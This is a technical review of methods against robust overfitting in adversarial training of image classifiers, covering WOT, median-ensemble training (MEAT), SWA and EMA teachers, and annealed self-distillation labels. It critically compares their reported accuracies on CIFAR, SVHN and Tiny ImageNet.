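WOT combines the changes between checkpoints rather than the checkpoints themselves. Let θ₀ be the weights at some point in training, and let Δ₁ to Δₖ be the changes to the weights over the next k stretches. Ordinary training ends up at θ₀ plus all the changes. WOT multiplies each change by its own coefficient:

$$\tilde\theta = \theta_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{k} \alpha_i\,\Delta_i, \qquad 0 \le \alpha_i \le 1$$

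If every coefficient is 1, this is the ordinary result, and if every coefficient is 0, the network goes back to θ₀. WOT chooses the coefficients that give the lowest loss under attack on held-out images:

$$\min_{0 \le \alpha_i \le 1}\ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\tilde\theta,\ x_{\text{held-out}}+\delta,\ y_{\text{held-out}})$$

With the default settings, the method starts after epoch 100 of 200 and repeats this cycle:

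1. Train as usual for 400 steps and store the change in the weights. Do this four times.
2. Set the coefficients to zero. Attack the held-out images, take a gradient step on the coefficients, and repeat.
3. Replace the current weights with θ̃, delete the stored changes and continue training from there.

On CIFAR-10, Huang and colleagues held out 1,000 training images. A cycle lasts just over four epochs with the remaining 49,000 images and a batch size of 128, so about 23 cycles fit into the second half of the run.

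The gradient for each coefficient has a simple form:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \alpha_i} = \nabla_\theta L(\tilde\theta)\cdot\Delta_i$$

A coefficient therefore grows if its change points towards a lower held-out loss, and otherwise stays at or returns to zero.

The block-wise version of WOT gives each part of the network its own coefficients. A ResNet-18 has six parts: the first layer, four groups of four layers, and the final layer. With four stored changes, that makes 24 coefficients instead of four. This is still far fewer than the network's roughly 11 million weights, and having so few coefficients limits how closely WOT can fit the held-out images.

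An average of checkpoints also weights the changes, but it can never count a later change more than an earlier one. WOT can.

### An example with two stored changes

Suppose that one stored change helps on held-out images and the other does harm. Let a be the coefficient of the helpful change, b that of the harmful one, and let the held-out loss under attack be

$$L = 1 + (1-a)^2 + b$$

At the start, a and b are both zero and the loss is 2. If the helpful change comes first, the loss falls to 1, and the harmful change then raises it back to 2. An equal average of the two checkpoints contains all of the first change and half of the second, so its loss is 1.5. WOT learns a = 1 and b = 0, which discards the harmful change and gives a loss of 1.

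In this case, early stopping does just as well, because it can pick the checkpoint between the two changes. WOT has an advantage over early stopping when the harmful change comes first:

| Order of changes | After first | After second | Equal average | Best checkpoint | WOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful, then harmful | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Harmful, then helpful | 3 | 2 | 2.25 | 2 | 1 |

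No checkpoint contains the helpful change without the harmful one before it, so neither early stopping nor an average can separate them.

The example assumes that each change has the same effect with or without the other. In a real network, training computes the second change from weights that already include the first, so the second may not work alone. Huang and colleagues limit the coefficients to between 0 and 1 to keep θ̃ close to weights the network had during training. When they removed this limit, accuracy under ten-step PGD was almost unchanged on CIFAR-10 (55.68% without the limit, 55.83% with it), but on CIFAR-100 the loss became undefined.

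### Results against SWA

Huang and colleagues compared WOT with early stopping and SWA on four datasets. These are the accuracies under AutoAttack of a ResNet-18 with plain adversarial training:

| Method | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | 45.72% | 47.43% | 23.69% | 14.39% |
| SWA | 40.24% | 48.61% | 23.90% | 17.94% |
| WOT, whole network | 50.42% | 48.36% | 24.41% | 17.10% |
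| WOT, block-wise | 51.83% | 48.96% | 25.26% | 18.77% |

Block-wise WOT did best on every dataset, but it beat SWA on CIFAR-10 by only 0.35 points, or 35 test images, and the standard deviation between runs was up to 0.3 points. The whole-network version did slightly worse than SWA on both CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. An EMA reached 47.94% on CIFAR-10, half a point above early stopping.

The block-wise version is usually better, but with TRADES on VGG-16, an older type of network, it scored 44.17% and the whole-network version scored 44.82%. In a block-wise run on a ResNet-18, the coefficients were large for the four middle groups of layers and small for the first and last layers, a difference that a single coefficient for the whole network cannot represent.

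On SVHN, SWA scored 5.48 points below early stopping, probably because it started too late. Huang and colleagues began SWA after the first learning rate cut, but Rice and colleagues found that robust overfitting on SVHN starts before that cut, so every checkpoint in the average had probably overfitted already. Hwang and colleagues found the onset of overfitting on SVHN so inconsistent that they averaged from the beginning of training, and their accuracy rose. Their method also fed the average back into training and resampled hard images, so the earlier start may not explain the whole gain.

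WOT's success on SVHN is harder to explain. If it also started at the default epoch 100, it began from overfitted weights and could discard later changes but not undo earlier ones. Yet it finished 6.11 points above early stopping. Either later training reversed some of the overfitting, or WOT started earlier on this dataset, which would make the comparison with SWA uneven.

The SVHN baseline also looks weak. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022), a ResNet-18 without any averaging reached 47.66% with plain adversarial training and 51.06% with TRADES, though the checkpoints were chosen on test data, which slightly favours them. Against these figures, WOT would keep most of its advantage over plain adversarial training but lose nearly all of its advantage over TRADES.

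### Two reruns of SWA that disagree

SWA also did badly in one of Huang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, which used TRADES and a WRN-34-10. It lowered AutoAttack accuracy from 53.08% to 51.43%, while block-wise WOT raised it to 54.33%.

The regularisation study from 2022 used the same architecture and training methods and found the opposite. Its networks without SWA had nearly the same accuracies as those of Huang and colleagues, which makes the two studies easier to compare than most:

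| Training method | SWA begins | Without SWA | With SWA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | After the first learning-rate cut | 51.77% | 52.25% |
| Plain | Before the first learning-rate cut | 51.35% | 53.98% |
| TRADES | After the first learning-rate cut | 53.08% | 51.43% |
| TRADES | Before the first learning-rate cut | 53.16% | 54.31% |

The rows with the later start come from Huang and colleagues. Their block-wise WOT reached 53.89% with plain training and 54.33% with TRADES. SWA in the other study matched both results almost exactly without any learned coefficients.

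Besides the starting point, the studies differ in training length and choice of checkpoint. The 2022 study trained for 120 epochs, started SWA ten epochs before the first cut and kept the checkpoint that did best under ten-step PGD. Huang and colleagues trained for 200 epochs and, at least with plain training, reported SWA's last checkpoint. SWA therefore had less time to decline in the 2022 study, and early stopping kept any decline out of the reported result.

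SWA did not help every method in the 2022 study. It lowered MART from 50.95% to 48.94%, but according to the study, MART with SWA works poorly at the usual weight decay. In the main comparison, which used a lower weight decay, MART with SWA reached 51.84%. The drop may therefore be due more to the settings than to averaging.

### Testing the claim of complete prevention

The evidence for complete prevention is a comparison of the best and last checkpoints on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, all with plain adversarial training:

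| Network and method | Best | Last | Best-last gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, no averaging | 48.02% | 42.48% | 5.54 |
| ResNet-18, SWA | 48.93% | 48.61% | 0.32 |
| ResNet-18, whole-network WOT | 48.04% | 48.36% | −0.32 |
| ResNet-18, block-wise WOT | 48.90% | 48.96% | −0.06 |
| WRN-34-10, no averaging | 51.77% | 46.78% | 4.99 |
| WRN-34-10, SWA | 53.38% | 52.25% | 1.13 |
| WRN-34-10, whole-network WOT | 52.84% | 52.88% | −0.04 |
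| WRN-34-10, block-wise WOT | 52.23% | 53.89% | −1.66 |

The gaps for WOT are all negative because Huang and colleagues chose the best checkpoint with ten-step PGD on validation images and then measured it with AutoAttack. For block-wise WOT on the larger network, the chosen checkpoint scored at least 1.66 points below the true peak. If WOT had learned its coefficients from the same validation images, those images were also no longer new to the network.

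The table therefore does not rule out a small decline from an unmeasured peak. The curves of test accuracy under ten-step PGD are better evidence. They show no drop after epoch 100 for either network, so it is fair to conclude that WOT prevents any sizeable decline on CIFAR-10 over 200 epochs. The high final accuracies on SVHN, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet are encouraging, but without a best checkpoint for comparison, the gap between best and final accuracy is unknown.

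SWA's gap of 0.32 points on the ResNet-18 is surprisingly small, given that other experiments found gaps of six points or more for an EMA. Much of the difference may be due to SWA weighting early and late checkpoints equally. Huang and colleagues also ran SWA with Chen and colleagues' code, whose example command turns on both SWA and distillation. They probably left distillation off, since their label is "AT+SWA", but if they left it on, it would have helped narrow the gap.

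The same table shows that the main comparison gives WOT an advantage. It compares WOT with the last SWA checkpoint, although the validation images that WOT needs could also have been used to decide when to stop SWA. When SWA is stopped this way, WOT's lead shrinks to 0.03 points on the ResNet-18 (48.96% for block-wise WOT against 48.93% for SWA) and 0.51 points on the WRN-34-10 (53.89% against 53.38%). The early-stopping baseline for the ResNet-18 is also higher in this table, at 48.02% rather than the 47.43% in the main comparison. Using the higher figure would reduce WOT's gain over early stopping from 1.53 points to 0.94.

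WOT avoids the decline mostly by slowing training down. The average coefficient became very small after epoch 150 for the ResNet-18 and after epoch 100 for the WRN-34-10. From then on, each cycle trained the network for about four epochs and then moved its weights most of the way back to where they had started, so memorisation could not build up over 100 epochs.

Huang and colleagues also plotted the loss around the final weights and found it flatter with WOT. It is also flatter with early stopping, so the flatness is not evidence of a separate cause.

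### What the held-out images contribute

WOT uses held-out images, as early stopping does, and combines stretches of training, as averaging does. Huang and colleagues ran three experiments that help separate the effects of these two features. All figures below are for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack.

| Method | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain training, last checkpoint | 42.48% |
| Plain training, early stopping | 47.43% |
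| Block-wise WOT, coefficients learned on training images | 41.02% |
| All weights trained on the held-out images | 45.26% |
| SWA, tuned on the held-out images | 48.22% |
| Whole-network WOT | 48.36% |
| Block-wise WOT | 48.96% |

When WOT learned its coefficients from training images, it lost nearly eight points and ended up below plain training. The network can fit those images by memorising them, so a change that adds memorisation looks helpful and gets a large coefficient. The protection against robust overfitting therefore comes from using held-out images, not from flexible coefficients alone.

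New images are not enough on their own either. Huang and colleagues also tested a version that kept WOT's schedule but used the held-out images to train all the network's weights. That version scored 2.17 points below early stopping, probably because millions of weights can easily memorise 1,000 images. WOT learns about 550 coefficients over a whole run, and most of them cannot do much harm because they only scale changes that came from the full training set.

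Combining helps much less than using the held-out images. Whole-network WOT beat tuned SWA by 0.14 points, which is within the noise, and block-wise WOT beat it by 0.74. The 0.74 margin slightly overstates WOT's advantage, because tuned SWA scored 0.39 points lower than SWA with its standard settings. Tuning should not make a method worse, so either the held-out images were poor for choosing that setting or the difference is due to chance.

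Huang and colleagues also found that requiring WOT's coefficients to add up to 1 lowered its CIFAR-10 accuracy under ten-step PGD from 55.83% to 53.12%. This rule prevents the coefficients from all being close to zero, so the network's weights have to change in every cycle. Capping each coefficient at 0.5, which still allows the weights to stay the same, lowered accuracy by only 0.49 points. The number of stored changes made little difference to accuracy under AutoAttack. These results suggest that WOT gains more from adjusting how much the weights change than from balancing one stretch of training against another.

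An obvious missing experiment is to keep or discard all four changes after each cycle, whichever gives the lower held-out loss. This would use the same images as WOT and restart training at the same moments, but without combining anything. If it matched whole-network WOT, the method would essentially be early stopping with repeated attempts to continue.

As the held-out set grew from 1,000 to 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 images, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 55.83% to 55.56%, 55.10% and 54.58%. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the smaller training set. A thousand images are apparently enough to set 24 coefficients, and it matters little which thousand are used. Across three random choices, robust accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.18 points. Rice and colleagues had found the same number sufficient for early stopping.

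Apart from the lost training images, WOT needs little extra time or memory. A hundred epochs with a ResNet-18 took 135 minutes instead of 129, and storing the changes raised memory use by about 10%.

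## Taking the median of checkpoints

WOT uses held-out images to choose which parts of training to keep. Median-ensemble adversarial training, or MEAT, is meant to reduce robust overfitting without them. For each weight in the network, it takes the median of the weight's past values instead of their mean. Hu, Yin and colleagues, who proposed the method in *MEAT*, argue that overfitted checkpoints contain abnormal weight values, and that taking the median removes these values instead of only diluting them, as averaging does.

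The idea comes from image processing. If a few pixels of a photograph have wildly wrong values, averaging each pixel with its neighbours spreads the errors, while taking the median of the neighbourhood removes them.

### Building the median model

MEAT works as follows.

1. Train in the ordinary way until epoch 60 of 120.
2. From then on, keep the weights of successive checkpoints.
3. For each weight i, take the median of its values in the n checkpoints saved so far:

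$$\tilde w_i = \mathrm{median}(w_{1,i},\ w_{2,i},\ \dots,\ w_{n,i})$$

4. After training, run the data through the resulting network once to recompute the batch-normalisation statistics.

The number of checkpoints grows as training goes on. With one per epoch, there would be about 60 at the end.

At test time, the median network takes no more resources to run than any single network. Training requires more storage than a running average would, because updating a median requires the old values. The large network in these experiments, WRN-34-10, has about 46 million weights, so 60 checkpoints take up roughly 11 gigabytes. That is a manageable amount of disk space, and the sorting takes little time compared with adversarial training.

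### When a median helps

Suppose one weight has the following values at five successive checkpoints:

| Values | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10, 0.11, 0.12, 0.11, 0.60 | 0.208 | 0.11 |
| 0.10, 0.11, 0.55, 0.58, 0.60 | 0.388 | 0.55 |

A median protects against abnormal values only while they are a minority. In the top row, a single abnormal value nearly doubles the mean but does not change the median. In the bottom row, the weight has moved to a new level and stayed there. If the old level of about 0.1 was the good one, the median is now further from it than the mean.

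Overfitting probably looks more like the bottom row. Overfitted checkpoints are consecutive, and each starts from the weights of the previous one, so their errors are not independent like those of faulty pixels. The learning rate is also low late in training, so a weight can hardly jump to 0.60 and back.

The median therefore protects against overfitting only for a limited time. If a run starts to overfit at epoch 80, then by epoch 100 it has 20 checkpoints from before that point and 20 from after it, and the overfitted checkpoints are the majority from then on. For the median to work until epoch 120, overfitting would have to start at epoch 90 or later.

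If a weight only moves in one direction, its values are already in order, so the median is the value from the middle checkpoint. If every weight behaved like this, MEAT would return exactly the checkpoint from epoch 90, and the method would amount to early stopping. The mean would give the same result if the weights drifted at a constant speed. If the drift slows as the learning rate falls, the median is closer to the final weights than the mean is, and so keeps more of the drift.

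The median also removes ordinary noise less efficiently than the mean. For independent, normally distributed errors, the median of many values has π/2 times the variance of their mean, so a median of 60 checkpoints removes about as much noise as a mean of 38. The median is more efficient only if extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution.

### Results against averaging and SEAT

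Hu and colleagues compared MEAT with plain adversarial training, with weight averaging and with SEAT, which combines an EMA with a gentle learning-rate schedule. These are the robust accuracies of a WRN-34-10 on CIFAR-10:

| Method | PGD-20, best to last | Gap | AutoAttack, best to last | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 48.93% to 44.42% | 4.51 | 45.62% to 41.99% | 3.63 |
| Weight averaging | 57.78% to 54.93% | 2.85 | 52.79% to 49.88% | 2.91 |
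| SEAT | 59.25% to 51.95% | 7.30 | 54.82% to 47.95% | 6.87 |
| MEAT | 60.08% to 58.89% | 1.19 | 55.20% to 54.26% | 0.94 |

MEAT has the highest peak and the smallest gap under both attacks. Its peak is only slightly above SEAT's (0.38 points under AutoAttack, or 38 test images). The difference is large by the end of training, when SEAT has lost almost seven points and MEAT less than one.

MEAT works less well on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 30.64% to 27.42% (3.22 points), while that of weight averaging fell from 28.83% to 25.19% (3.64 points). Taking the median raised accuracy by about two points throughout but hardly slowed the decline. The plain network also lost more on CIFAR-100 (5.50 points) than on CIFAR-10. MEAT may work less well on CIFAR-100 because overfitting started earlier there, so that overfitted checkpoints became the majority before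 training ended.

On CIFAR-10 under PGD-20, MEAT beat averaging by 2.30 points at the best checkpoint and 3.96 points at the last. The lead grew, but more than half of it was already there at the best checkpoint. This is odd if the benefit comes from dropping the abnormal values of overfitted checkpoints, because the lead should then start small and grow as the checkpoints overfit.

### Adding MEAT to other training methods

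Hu and colleagues also applied the median to checkpoints from TRADES, from MART and from FAT, which trains on deliberately milder attacks. They report PGD-20 accuracy on CIFAR-10, again with a WRN-34-10:

| Method | Alone, best to last | Gap | With MEAT, best to last | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 55.48% to 53.19% | 2.29 | 59.24% to 59.11% | 0.13 |
| MART | 56.24% to 51.78% | 4.46 | 58.75% to 55.78% | 2.97 |
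| FAT | 48.73% to 46.58% | 2.15 | 52.62% to 50.99% | 1.63 |

All three peaks rose by 2.5 to 3.9 points, but only TRADES's gap nearly closed. Without the median, FAT declined about as much as TRADES, yet the median removed only a quarter of FAT's gap. If the median reliably filtered out the damage of overfitting, we would expect it to help both methods about equally.

The experiment does not include an ordinary average of the same checkpoints, so it cannot separate the effect of taking the median from the effect of combining checkpoints in general. It also leaves out AutoAttack. This matters for MART because its accuracy at the last checkpoint was six points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD-20.

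### The evidence for abnormal weights

The direct evidence for abnormal weights is a histogram of the weights in the last convolutional layer. At the last checkpoint, the MEAT model's weights cluster more tightly than the other models' weights, which Hu and colleagues take as a sign that normal values have replaced abnormal ones.

The histogram shows how different weights are spread within one network, while the median is taken over each weight's own past values. A weight that is unusually large in all 60 checkpoints is just as large in the median, and a weight that fluctuates between ordinary values does not stand out in the histogram. A tighter cluster is also to be expected from almost any way of combining noisy checkpoints, because combining them removes some of the noise that widens the distribution.

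The size of the weights in one layer is also a poor guide to how a network behaves, because rescaling two neighbouring layers can give a very different weight histogram without changing any prediction.

Other researchers have linked robust overfitting to the overall size of the weights rather than to isolated abnormal ones. *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) suggests that a network needs larger weights to fit attacked training images, and that solutions with large weights generalise poorly. The paper presents this as a hypothesis that still needs large-scale testing. In *Improving Robustness with Adaptive Weight Decay* (2022), a strong penalty on the size of the weights removed robust overfitting in a WRN-28-10, but it also kept the network from fitting its training data and lowered its overall robustness, much as Rice and colleagues had found. If all the weights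 grow together over many epochs, most late checkpoints will have large weights, and so will their median.

Hu and colleagues also plotted the adversarial loss around the final weights and found it much smoother for MEAT than for plain training. This is consistent with their account but doesn't favor it over others. The loss grows sharper once overfitting begins, as *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* also reports, so any combination that relies heavily on earlier checkpoints should have a flatter loss than the last checkpoint.

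### A difference from prediction ensembles

Unlike averaging the checkpoints' weights, taking their median does not necessarily produce a network that predicts roughly what an ensemble of the checkpoints would. The median picks each weight separately, so it can combine values that never occurred in the same network.

For example, suppose a model outputs the sum of its three weights, and three checkpoints have weights (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Each checkpoint outputs 1, and so does the model with their average weights, (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). But the median of each weight is 0, so the median model outputs 0.

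In general, with w̄ for the mean weights and w̃ for the median weights, the outputs differ by about

$$f(\tilde w) - f(\bar w) \approx \nabla f(\bar w)\cdot(\tilde w - \bar w)$$

A weight's median and mean are equal when its values across checkpoints are symmetric around the mean. MEAT's high accuracy shows that combining weights from different checkpoints by median did no serious harm in practice, perhaps because the median and mean were close for most weights. If so, a few unusual weights must account for MEAT's entire advantage over averaging the same checkpoints.

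This would be easy to test with saved checkpoints. One could count the weights whose median is far from their mean, switch only those weights from mean to median, and measure robust accuracy. Another good test would be a trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest tenth of each weight's values and averages the rest. If rare abnormal values cause the problem, the trimmed mean should do about as well as the median.

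### Which average MEAT was compared with

*MEAT* describes the competing method, weight averaging, in two ways. Its analysis of why the method fails defines averaging as an EMA with a fixed decay. In discussing the results, Hu and colleagues instead describe averaging as giving every checkpoint equal weight, and they use this to explain why SEAT, which uses an EMA, declines much more.

An EMA consists mostly of recent weights, while MEAT treats all checkpoints since epoch 60 alike. If MEAT was compared with an EMA, it may have won only because it draws more on older checkpoints. If it was compared with an equal average of the same checkpoints, the comparison isolates the effect of the median.

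The main results fit an equal average better than an EMA. Under steady drift, an equal average declines half as fast as the run. Half of the plain network's 4.51-point decline is about 2.3 points, not far from the observed 2.85. But in a separate ResNet-18 experiment, Hu and colleagues saw the average decline about as fast as the plain network, as an EMA would. They may have used a different average in each experiment.

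The average used by Hu and colleagues may also have been weaker than it could have been. In the 2022 regularisation study discussed above, SWA began before the first learning-rate cut and reached 53.98% under AutoAttack, with the same architecture and number of epochs (120). That is 1.19 points above the result Hu and colleagues report for their average, or about half of MEAT's lead at the best checkpoint. The two papers used different settings, so this is only a hint.

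### The low plain-training baseline

The plain network in this comparison is unusually weak, with a best accuracy of 45.62% under AutoAttack. *Data Augmentation Alone Can Improve Adversarial Training* (Li and Spratling, 2023) reports 53.42% for the same architecture at the best checkpoint and 48.22% at the last, so even its fully overfitted network did better. Compared with the 53.42% result, MEAT's gain is 1.78 points rather than 9.58.

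The learning-rate schedule may explain part of the deficit. Hu and colleagues lowered the rate gradually, and Rice and colleagues had found that gradual schedules give single networks a lower peak. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification*, also used a gradual schedule and measured only 47.78% for a plain WRN-32-10.

It does not explain the drop in clean accuracy, though. In most experiments, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 holds steady or rises while robust accuracy declines. In Hu and colleagues' plain runs, clean accuracy fell from 85.23% to 80.50% on CIFAR-10 and from 60.29% to 53.59% on CIFAR-100. These runs probably had a problem besides ordinary robust overfitting. If the averaged and median models came from similar runs, the median may have been correcting a problem that a better-tuned run does not have.

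### Averaging checkpoints that do not decline

One result in the same experiments makes the median look unnecessary. IDBH ("improved diversity and balanced hardness") is an augmentation method by Li and Spratling. It flips each training image at random, crops it and shifts the remainder to a random position, changes the colours or distorts the shape, and then may erase a patch.

Li and Spratling designed it after measuring what makes an augmentation useful. They defined hardness as

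$$\text{hardness} = \frac{\text{robust accuracy on original test images}}{\text{robust accuracy on augmented test images}}$$

using a network trained without augmentation. That network had a robust accuracy of 46.93%, so a distortion that lowers it to 30% has a hardness of 1.56. Harder augmentations narrowed the best-last gap, but beyond some point they lowered robust accuracy as well. More varied augmentations of the same hardness narrowed the gap and generally improved both clean and robust accuracy.

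When Hu and colleagues combined IDBH with plain weight averaging, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD-20 fell from 60.92% at the best checkpoint to 60.88% at the last. With the median instead of the average, it fell from 61.08% to 60.93%. Under AutoAttack, the average fell from 55.72% to 55.70% and the median from 56.13% to 55.89%. When the individual checkpoints hardly declined, the average hardly declined either, and the median improved on it by less than half a point.

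This does not refute the abnormal-weight hypothesis, because IDBH could work by preventing abnormal weights from forming. But it does mean that averaging can work without a median when the checkpoints being averaged are good. The DeepMind team had drawn a similar conclusion from CutMix, and *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) still cites that conclusion.

Li and Spratling trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with different augmentations and tested single and averaged networks with AutoAttack, over three runs each. AutoAugment and TrivialAugment apply mixtures of standard distortions, and IDBH has a weak and a strong setting.

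| Augmentation | Single, best to last | Gap | Averaged, best to last | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flips and crops | 48.21% to 42.46% | 5.75 | 49.18% to 42.93% | 6.25 |
| Cutout | 49.18% to 47.75% | 1.43 | 50.18% to 48.76% | 1.42 |
| CutMix | 49.73% to 48.09% | 1.64 | 50.57% to 47.50% | 3.07 |
| AutoAugment | 49.15% to 48.71% | 0.44 | 49.53% to 49.59% | −0.06 |
| TrivialAugment | 48.83% to 48.62% | 0.21 | 49.25% to 49.42% | −0.17 |
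| IDBH, weak | 50.34% to 48.94% | 1.40 | 51.73% to 49.88% | 1.85 |
| IDBH, strong | 50.74% to 49.99% | 0.75 | 51.49% to 50.77% | 0.72 |

Except with CutMix, the averaged network's gap was within about half a point of the single network's. Averaging raised every peak by 0.4 to 1.4 points and left the decline roughly unchanged.

On the larger WRN-34-10, Li and Spratling's results conflict with those of Hu and colleagues, who found nearly no loss. In Li and Spratling's weak-IDBH run, the average's accuracy under AutoAttack fell 3.60 points, from 57.70% to 54.10%. The runs differ in length and schedule. Li and Spratling trained for 200 epochs and cut the learning rate tenfold at epochs 100 and 150, which left far more time for overfitting. IDBH alone is evidently not enough to prevent overfitting in a large network over such a run. When they added AWP, the single network lost only 0.20 points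 (57.88% to 57.68%), and the average lost 0.03 (58.16% to 58.13%).

Liu (2023), in *Revisiting and Advancing Adversarial Training Through A Simple Baseline*, eliminated the gap between the best and last checkpoints without averaging, by combining IDBH with a squared-error loss and a learning rate that rises once and then falls to zero. A single ResNet-18 reached its best AutoAttack accuracy, 51.54%, at the last checkpoint. Averaging raised this to 52.30%, also at the last checkpoint.

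### Later work

There appears to be no independent replication of MEAT from 2025 or 2026, and newer methods have gone back to averages. Liu and colleagues move the weights part of the way back after every epoch and continue training from there:

$$\theta'_n = \lambda\,\theta'_{n-1} + (1-\lambda)\,\theta_n, \qquad \lambda = \frac{n+1}{n+10}$$

Here θ'ₙ₋₁ denotes the weights at the start of epoch n, and θₙ denotes the weights at the end. The network keeps 45% of the change from epoch 10 but only 7% of the change from epoch 120. The method therefore slows training more and more, much as WOT's small coefficients do.

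Combined with an extra loss term, MEAT narrowed the AutoAttack gap of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from 4.97 points to 0.83 and raised its peak accuracy from 46.33% to 48.80%. Without that term, MEAT raised the accuracy of a WRN-32-10 by 4.03 points under PGD-20 but by only 0.57 under AutoAttack. Liu and colleagues did not include MEAT in their comparison.

*Adversarial training via multi-guidance and historical memory enhancement* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2025) also uses an EMA, with an added memory factor that helps it retain the weights of earlier, less robust models. Its reported accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 is 55.48%, close to MEAT's 55.20%, and its reported improvement over standard adversarial training is 10.92%. If that means percentage points, the baseline was 44.56%, even lower than the one in the MEAT experiments.

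## Using the averaged model to guide training

MEAT, SEAT and an ordinary EMA do not change the training run, so the checkpoints they combine overfit as much as they would have anyway. Other methods use the averaged model to guide training. Some use it as a teacher and train the network to match its predictions. Another, designed for catastrophic overfitting, returns to it when training goes wrong.

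### The average as a teacher

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Alleviating Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training With Consistency Regularization*, borrowed the "mean teacher" from semi-supervised learning, where only some training images have labels. The network being trained is the student, and its EMA is the teacher. For an image x with label y and attacked version x′, the loss is

$$L(f_s(x'),\,y) + w\,\|f_s(x') - f_t(x)\|^2$$

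Here f_s and f_t are the probabilities from the student and the teacher. The teacher gets the unaltered image, so the second term pushes the student's prediction on the attacked image to match the teacher's prediction on the original. The attack raises both terms. The second term is added at the first learning-rate cut (epoch 100 of 200 on CIFAR-10), and its weight w grows gradually to 30 for a ResNet-18. The teacher is the final model.

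These are the accuracies under AutoAttack at the best checkpoint:

| Dataset and network | Plain | Plain with teacher | TRADES | TRADES with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 46.96% | 50.75% | 49.57% | 51.16% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 51.56% | 53.46% | 52.14% | 55.03% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 24.13% | 26.03% | 24.20% | 25.72% |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 46.41% | 50.71% | 43.20% | 50.68% |

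The teacher helped in every case, but these results do not include the best-last gap. Zhang and colleagues measured overfitting as robust accuracy on training images minus robust accuracy on test images at the last checkpoint. For the plain ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, this difference fell from 42.05 points to 17.41. It can shrink because the network fits its training images less closely, even if its test accuracy still declines after the peak.

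It is also unclear how much the averaging contributes. In an ablation, a version without the EMA was less robust than the teacher at first, but ended with similar robust accuracy and almost the same gap between training and test images. Zhang and colleagues concluded that most of the benefit comes from the extra loss term. They don't make clear whether this version was trained without an averaged teacher or was simply the student from the same run. If it was the student, the comparison shows only that the student catches up with its teacher. A slower average did work better, with a decay of 0.999 beating 0.99 and 0.9, so the choice of teacher matters at least somewhat.

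Wang, Li and colleagues measured the best-last gap for a similar method. Because an EMA declines along with the student network it follows, they wanted to improve both at once. They added a loss term that penalises the difference between the two networks' predictions on the same attacked image. Under the usual tenfold learning-rate cut, both overfitted much less with this term.

The full method, ReBAT, adds a smaller learning-rate cut. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy under AutoAttack was 51.13% at the best checkpoint and 51.22% at the last. But an EMA with a small cut and no teacher term had already reached 50.81% and barely declined, so the teacher may add only a few tenths of a point to the peak. ReBAT's gap between the best and last checkpoints was 0.31 points on CIFAR-100 and 0.75 on Tiny ImageNet.

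A teacher can also pass its overfitting on to the student. Lee and Chung trained students to match a fixed checkpoint from an earlier run of the same network. Using the best checkpoint as the teacher reduced the student's robust overfitting, but using the last one made it worse. An EMA teacher changes during training, and with a decay of 0.999 and batches of 128 images, its average covers only about the last 2.6 epochs, so if the student slowly overfits, the teacher soon does too.

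### Softened labels

Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification (ADR) uses the averaged model's predictions to build a new label for each image. In *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training*, Wu, Wang and Chen (2023) aimed to keep the model from memorising labels that are too certain for attacked images.

1. Run the EMA on the unaltered image, divide its raw outputs by a temperature τ, and convert them into probabilities p_t. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even.
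2. Decide how much of the label should come from the EMA. The share starts from a scheduled value λ and shrinks if the EMA prefers a wrong class:

$$\lambda_x = \lambda - \left(p_t(\text{top class}) - p_t(\text{correct class})\right)$$

3. Set any negative share to zero, then mix the EMA's prediction with the one-hot label y:

$$\text{new label} = \lambda_x\,p_t + (1-\lambda_x)\,y$$

The attack and the weight update both use the new label.

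Suppose the EMA's weight λ is 0.8 and the EMA gives a cat image 50% for "cat" and 30% for "dog". The new label is then 60% cat and 24% dog. If the EMA instead gives 30% for "cat" and 50% for "dog", its weight λ_x drops to 0.6, and the label becomes 58% cat and 30% dog. The correct class always stays ahead in the new label. When a wrong class leads by d in the EMA's prediction, the correct class leads in the label by 1 − λ_x(1 + d). Because λ_x is λ − d (or zero if d exceeds λ), this lead is at least 1 − λ.

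On CIFAR-10, λ rises from 0.7 to 0.95 during training and τ falls from 2.5 to 2, so the labels depend more on the EMA as it improves. The method needs one extra forward pass per batch, which raised the time per epoch for a ResNet-18 from 81 to 83 seconds.

Wu and colleagues report these accuracies under AutoAttack for a ResNet-18, without averaging the final weights:

| Dataset and training | One-hot labels, best to last | Gap | ADR, best to last | Gap |
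|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, plain | 48.81% to 43.19% | 5.62 | 50.38% to 47.18% | 3.20 |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 50.10% to 48.17% | 1.93 | 51.02% to 50.40% | 0.62 |
| CIFAR-100, plain | 24.95% to 19.66% | 5.29 | 26.87% to 24.23% | 2.64 |
| CIFAR-100, TRADES | 24.71% to 23.78% | 0.93 | 26.42% to 25.15% | 1.27 |
| Tiny ImageNet, plain | 18.06% to 15.86% | 2.20 | 19.46% to 18.83% | 0.63 |
| Tiny ImageNet, TRADES | 17.35% to 16.40% | 0.95 | 19.17% to 18.86% | 0.31 |

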